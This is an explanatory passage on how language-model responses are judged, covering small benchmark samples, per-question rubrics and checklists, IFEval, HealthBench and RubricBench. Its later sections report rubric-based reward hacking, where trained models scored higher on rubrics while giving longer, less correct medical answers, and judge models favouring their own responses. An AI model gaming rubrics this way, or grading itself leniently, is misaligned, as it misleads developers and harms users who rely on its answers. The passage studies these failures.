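| Qwen2.5-7B | 41 | 11 | 28 | 58.1% | 48% to 68% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 41 | 7 | 32 | 55.6% | 45% to 66% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 42 | 4 | 34 | 55.0% | 44% to 66% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 40 | 11 | 29 | 56.9% | 47% to 67% |

Every interval includes 50%, so none of these results would be convincing alone. All five favour the new method, which is stronger evidence, but they aren't independent tests because they share the same questions and judge. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also preferred the new method for all five models, so the results are less likely to be due to a quirk of GPT-4.1, but the sample of questions is no larger.

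Liu and colleagues also pooled the Vicuna results with 400 comparisons from two other sets. For three models, the 95% interval for the share of wins minus the share of losses began just above zero. For the smallest Qwen, it ran from 0.2 to 16.0 percentage points. For the other two models, the interval included zero. The new method probably helps a little, but the Vicuna questions contribute only a small part of the evidence.

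On AlpacaEval 2, the new method had the highest length-controlled win rate for all five models. Its lead over the best alternative ranged from 0.02 to 1.5 points. The smallest lead, 16.87% against 16.85%, is equivalent to about a sixth of one question, so it makes sense to call it an improvement only as part of a pattern across models.

Liu and colleagues' training data came partly from Open Assistant and HH-RLHF, which also supplied 317 of AlpacaEval's 805 questions (39%). The test questions came from separate portions of those collections, so this isn't necessarily leakage, but the models were trained on the same kinds of request. That may explain part of their improvement over the original models. The comparison between the competing methods is still reasonably fair, because they used the same training data.

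A 2025 comparison of ways to select training data shows how unstable small sets can be. Zhang and colleagues used the Vicuna and Koala questions with three larger sets, 1,030 questions in all. One of their methods was simply to pick training examples at random. As the share of examples rose from 20% to 50%, the scores of the resulting models, converted from win scores to win rates, were:

| Share of training data | Vicuna-bench (80 questions) | Koala (180) | All five sets (1,030) |
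|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 62% | 56% | 51% |
| 30% | 53% | 52% | 51% |
| 40% | 56% | 54% | 54% |
| 50% | 60% | 59% | 55% |

The combined results show no fall as data is added, though a reader who saw only the Vicuna column might conclude that adding data first does a lot of harm and then helps. The 62% mentioned earlier for Zhang and colleagues' own method, which used 30% of the data, is far more than chance could explain. The ± 0.06 after the corresponding win score in their table seems to be the spread between the five sets, not the sampling error. For random selection with 30% of the data, that spread is only 0.01, while the sampling error should be about 0.03.

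These are sensible uses of old questions if researchers combine several sets, compare all methods on the same questions and report the uncertainty. Small research models are still far from saturating AlpacaEval 2, where those in Liu and colleagues' study won between 3% and 27% of the time. Leakage also matters less when every method starts from the same model, because they all start with the same exposure to the questions. Neither point applies to comparisons of leading models from different companies, so the old sets are much less suitable for those.

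Researchers also use AlpacaEval to check that a change to a model does no harm, but a small sample can make the change look safer than it is. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?*, adjust a model's activations when a prompt seems dangerous, and use AlpacaEval and five other tests to see whether ordinary performance suffers. Similar scores before and after don't rule out a loss of a point or two. But they also counted how often the method adjusted activations on these ordinary prompts. It never did so for Qwen3-8B, and did so on only 3.78% of them for Llama-3.1-8B. These counts are stronger evidence than the scores, because the method can't make a response worse when it adjusts nothing.

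## Do checklists and rubrics written for each question solve the problem?

Checklists and rubrics written for each question solve part of the problem. A good rubric specifies in advance what a response to a particular request must contain, which can make the judge's verdicts much more accurate and lets other people dispute the standard. But language models often write poor rubrics, and even rubrics written by physicians miss errors that nobody expected. Models trained on rubric scores can also learn to score higher while giving worse answers.

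### A rubric for the campfire question

HELM Instruct uses five general criteria, such as completeness, so the judge has to work out what a complete answer about campfires would contain. A rubric for this question could list that content in five points, each worth one mark. The response that Zhang and colleagues quote just lists the type of wood, the size of the fire and its location as things to consider.

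| What the response must do | Does the quoted response do it? |
|---|---|
| Recommend a safe place, such as bare ground away from tents and branches | No, it mentions location but gives no advice |
| Name tinder, kindling and larger pieces of dry wood | No, it mentions only "the type of wood" |
| Explain how to arrange the wood so that air can get in | No |
| Explain how to light the fire and keep it going | No |
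| Explain how to put the fire out completely | No |

The response scores 0 out of 5. A lenient judge might give it 2 for mentioning location and wood, so the score still depends somewhat on the judge.

This rubric has an obvious gap. A response that covers all five points and recommends pouring petrol on the flames would get full marks. The usual remedy is a criterion with a negative weight. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a 2026 paper on training with rubrics, gives the standard formula:

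score = (sum of the weights of all criteria that apply) / (sum of the positive weights),

with any result below 0 counted as 0. If recommending petrol has a weight of −3, the dangerous response scores (5 − 3)/5, or 40%.

A less obvious gap is that a response asking where the user is camping and whether it is raining scores zero, as does one that warns of a summer fire ban and suggests a stove. Either could be the best response for some users.

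### WildBench

*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,024 requests from real conversations in WildChat, each with its own checklist. It excludes requests that three language models all rated as easy. Its requests average 979 characters, compared with 165 in AlpacaEval, and some include earlier turns of the conversation.

GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus wrote a checklist of five to ten questions for each request, and people reviewed them. For a user who wanted a poetic essay about the G20 summit, the checklist includes whether the essay has more than 1,200 words, refers to ancient Indian history and uses beautiful language. A judge can count the words, but deciding whether the language is beautiful depends on taste as much as it would without a checklist.

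WildBench has two scoring methods, both with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge:

- **WB-Score:** The judge uses the checklist to describe a response's strengths and weaknesses, then gives it a mark S from 1 to 10. The score is the average of 2(S − 5), so a barely acceptable 5 becomes 0. The leaderboard appears to multiply this by ten, in which case GPT-4o's 65.3 corresponds to an average mark of about 8.3.
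- **WB-Reward:** The judge compares the response with those of three baseline models. "Much better" is worth 1, "slightly better" 0.5 and a tie 0, with the matching negative values for losses. A slight win can be turned into a tie if the winning response is much longer.

Neither method counts how many checklist questions a response satisfies. The judge can let one failure outweigh six successes, which is sensible, but the overall verdict still depends on how the judge weighs the answers.

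The reported agreement with people is on how models rank, not on individual verdicts. Among the top six models, WB-Reward had a correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena's ratings on hard English prompts, WB-Score 0.95, and length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 0.89. Across all 14 models, however, WB-Score's correlation was 0.94 and AlpacaEval's was 0.95.

These figures are also weak evidence about the effect of the checklists, because WildBench uses different requests and a different judging prompt. When Lin and colleagues removed only the checklists, WB-Score's correlation fell from 0.925 to 0.905. With so few models, the drop could easily be due to chance.

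### HealthBench

For OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations about health, or about ten per conversation, according to *Dissecting HealthBench*. Some criteria reward content that a response should contain, and others penalise content it should avoid. A judge model, GPT-4.1 in OpenAI's own tests, decides whether the response meets each criterion.

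*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by physicians on whether a response met a criterion. Two physicians usually judged each case, and they disagreed 22.5% of the time. GPT-4.1, with a macro F1 of 0.709, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

*Macro F1* is the average of two scores, one for the "met" verdicts and one for the "not met" verdicts. Each score combines precision and recall with the same formula as ROUGE-L. Since 77% of the physicians' verdicts were "met", a judge that always answered "met" would be 77% accurate but have a macro F1 of only 0.44, the average of 0.87 and 0.

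So yes-or-no criteria don't eliminate disagreement, even among experts. But the verdicts cover only 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations, such as whether a response makes an emergency referral clear. Agreement may differ on criteria that name a particular drug or dose. Results were better on *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, where the judge's macro F1 was 0.84 against one group of physicians and 0.81 against another, on 82,500 verdicts each.

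Physicians disagreed more often when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, but not when the medical question itself was uncertain. As in Malaviya and colleagues' experiment, missing context explained only a small part of the disagreement.

### What a program can check

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which uses a program instead of a judge to score responses. Its 541 prompts contain 25 kinds of checkable instruction, such as a word limit, a required keyword or a ban on commas. IFEval reports the share of individual instructions a model follows, which was 84% for GPT-4 in 2023, and the share of prompts in which it follows all of them, which was 77%.

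Even simple checks can go wrong. If the prompt specifies a closing sentence and the model puts it in bold, the extra asterisks make an exact comparison fail. IFEval therefore also has a "loose" score. The program tries every combination of removing the asterisks, the first line and the last line, and accepts the response if any of the eight versions, including the original, passes. But this can also accept a response that exceeds the word limit only because of its opening line.

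The more serious limitation is that the program checks only part of what a prompt asks for. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, where and in what year, and limits the answer to fewer than 487 words. The program checks only the length, so a response that names the wrong person passes. Another prompt asks the model to repeat the request and then give a funny name for a new time zone, but the program checks only whether the request was repeated.

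IFEval therefore measures a different ability from the tests with judges. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), selecting better training examples improved the quality of models' answers but not their IFEval scores. IFBench, a harder successor, has 58 kinds of constraint, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026). But adding more constraints of this type wouldn't measure qualities such as whether a joke is funny.

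### Do rubrics improve the verdicts?

The strongest evidence that checklists and rubrics can solve the problem comes from *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 1,147 pairs of responses for which people had already chosen the better one. Annotators then wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the responses. The table shows how often judges picked the response that people preferred.

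| Judge | No rubric | Rubric the judge wrote itself | Rubric written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The gains from human-written rubrics are very large, partly because of how the researchers chose the pairs. In many of them, the worse response is better formatted, more confident or at least one and a half times as long as the better one. That is why some judges did worse than guessing when they had no rubric. A rubric would probably help less on ordinary pairs.

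Other studies found smaller or less consistent benefits. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested eight judges with six kinds of checklist, all written by GPT-4o. They used a checklist only when a judge's repeated verdicts on the same responses conflicted. This significantly improved pairwise comparisons in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist, but didn't significantly improve ratings of single responses in any.

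Sometimes a judge may need only a correct answer rather than a full rubric. According to *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), weak and strong judges gave similar marks when they had a rubric, but their ability mattered when they didn't. However, reliability was 0.88 with the full rubric and 0.89 with only the official answer. That result can't apply to poems and travel plans, which have no official answer.

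Rubrics can also make judges agree more with one another without making them agree more with people. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying a rubric's wording increased agreement among judges on a set of summaries but didn't detectably change their agreement with human experts. On HealthBench, clarifying the wording didn't detectably change the judges' agreement with one another either.

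Some of the remaining errors occur when judges apply the criteria. *RubricEval* (2026) tested whether judges could tell if a response met a given criterion. On easy cases, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, a small Qwen model was right about 65% of the time and the strongest open models about 90%. Even commercial models struggled on the hard cases.

Judges also favour their own responses when they use rubrics. A program can check whether a response follows IFEval's instructions, so *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) used them to find out when judges were too generous. In the worst case, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to overrate its own responses as those of unrelated models. The bias was still much smaller than in pairwise comparisons. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, though, removing the rubric didn't affect judges' preference for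 their own medical answers in a way that suggests rubrics control the bias.

### Can a model write the rubric?

In the table above, rubrics that judges wrote for themselves gave only about a tenth to two fifths of the improvement that human-written ones did. Different methods of generating rubrics recovered 26% to 54% of the points people had listed, and most of the points the models wrote matched none of the human ones. Generating more rubrics for each request didn't help.

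The models' rubrics tended to list features of a typical answer without addressing whether the request made sense. One user asked for Java code to convert every possible SQL query into the format of another database, MongoDB. The human rubric required the response to acknowledge that this was unrealistic and state which queries it would handle. The model's rubric required particular libraries that the user hadn't mentioned, which led the judge to reject the response that was honest about its limits.

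Some evidence, however, suggests that rubrics written by models can be more useful than those written by people. *Writer-R1* (2026) used rubrics as feedback to improve three DeepSeek models' writing. Rubrics written by Kimi-K2 led to better scores than human-curated criteria for all three, for example 0.809 instead of 0.803. The differences are small, and a rubric that helps a writer may not help a judge match people's verdicts.

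Giving the model more material, such as a reference solution or marked examples, may also help. *SoK* (2026), a review of legal marking, found that generated rubrics had so far fallen short of experts' rubrics, but in those comparisons the model hadn't been given a reference solution. In essay scoring, rubrics refined with human-marked examples did as well as detailed human-written ones.

### Errors that nobody listed

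Experts can't foresee everything either. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted medical errors in otherwise unchanged responses and scored both versions with the benchmarks' own rubrics. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, invented studies and missed emergencies. Clinicians reviewed a sample of the errors and judged about 80% of those serious enough to change a diagnosis or treatment.

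On HealthBench, the original and the version with the error most often got the same score. The original's win rate, counting each tie as half a win, was 0.599, where 0.5 means the rubric can't distinguish the two at all. If 60% of the pairs had tied, for instance, the original would have won 30% and the version with the error 10%. On HealthBench Professional, which has only about two criteria per question, the win rate was close to 0.5.

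Rubrics did best when a criterion covered the fact that had changed. A physician can anticipate that a response might fail to send someone with chest pain to hospital, and write a criterion for it. But a number can be wrong in endless ways, and wrong doses were among the errors that rubrics caught least often. One response with a dose a hundred times too high scored the same as the version with the safe dose.

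Adding a criterion for each known type of error helped the judge catch 91% of the invented evidence, but the judge also often flagged real studies as invented, especially recent ones. Searching for evidence on each claim found about 78% of the planted errors in a sample of tied pairs. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original responses, and nobody checked how many of the flagged claims were real mistakes. Farrow and colleagues planted the errors, so their study shows that a good HealthBench score doesn't rule out such mistakes, but not how often current models make them.

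### Training a model to satisfy the list

Developers also use rubric scores as rewards in training, which rewards models for exploiting any gaps in the rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions this way. Three leading models then compared it with the original. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it.

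On a scale of 1 to 7, training raised the responses' completeness by 1.07 points, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The judges without a rubric were also language models, but their preference for the shorter responses is fairly convincing because many such judges favour longer ones. The model's HealthBench score rose throughout training, so anyone relying on that test alone would have concluded that the model was steadily improving.

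One reason may be that it is easier to list what a response should include than everything it should avoid. About 90% of the weight in the training rubrics rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Weak judges made matters worse by sometimes giving credit for meeting half of a two-part requirement or, like the lenient judge of the campfire response, for only mentioning the right topic. A stronger judge reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them.

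*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to adding up the points. Training raised a four-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on HealthBench's specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. The model's score on HealthBench's general physician-written criteria, which the training hadn't used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model produced nearly 11,000 characters and still failed both general criteria for that case.

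If a rubric simply adds up marks, a model can make up for missing the crucial advice by including several easy points. Instead, a rubric can group related criteria and give credit only if the response meets all of them. Suppose the campfire rubric put choosing a safe location and putting out the fire in one group, worth two marks. A response that explained everything except how to put out the fire would then score 60% instead of 80%. Grouping the medical criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss. A version with further changes reached 36.8, still far below the untrained model.

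The harm isn't universal, however. The same study had two judges compare the trained and untrained models without a rubric in four areas:

| Area | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66% | 94% |
| Science | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | 0% | 1% |

Training on rubrics apparently improved the writing a great deal by these judges' standards. The judges disagreed almost completely on science, so whether training helped there depends on which judge you believe.

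### Who decides what belongs on the list?

A written rubric makes this kind of criticism possible. By reading the lists, researchers could work out how much of the weight went to including particular content, or which errors had no criterion. Nobody can inspect a crowdworker's unstated reasons for preferring one response.

But a rubric reflects its writer's view of what makes a good response, and the judge then applies that view to every model. One *RubricBench* user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the response to ask for the rate and avoid guessing, so a response that assumed a 3% rate lost the comparison. Yet someone who wanted a rough idea might be glad to learn that 120,000 would grow to about 291,000 at 3% a year, as long as the response stated the assumption.

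A rubric may not capture everything its writer cares about. *ExpertLongBench* (2025) notes that instructors often mark students' work on expectations that aren't in the rubric the students see. Other rubrics are too strict. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) lists narrow requirements that the user never asked for among the common faults of medical rubrics.

For law exams, *SoK* recommends treating an expert's list as a reference instead of the only right answer. This is one way to handle good responses that nobody foresaw, because someone would examine a response that departs from the list before marking it down. Experts would have more work, but they could add good new answers to the rubric so that later models would get credit for them.
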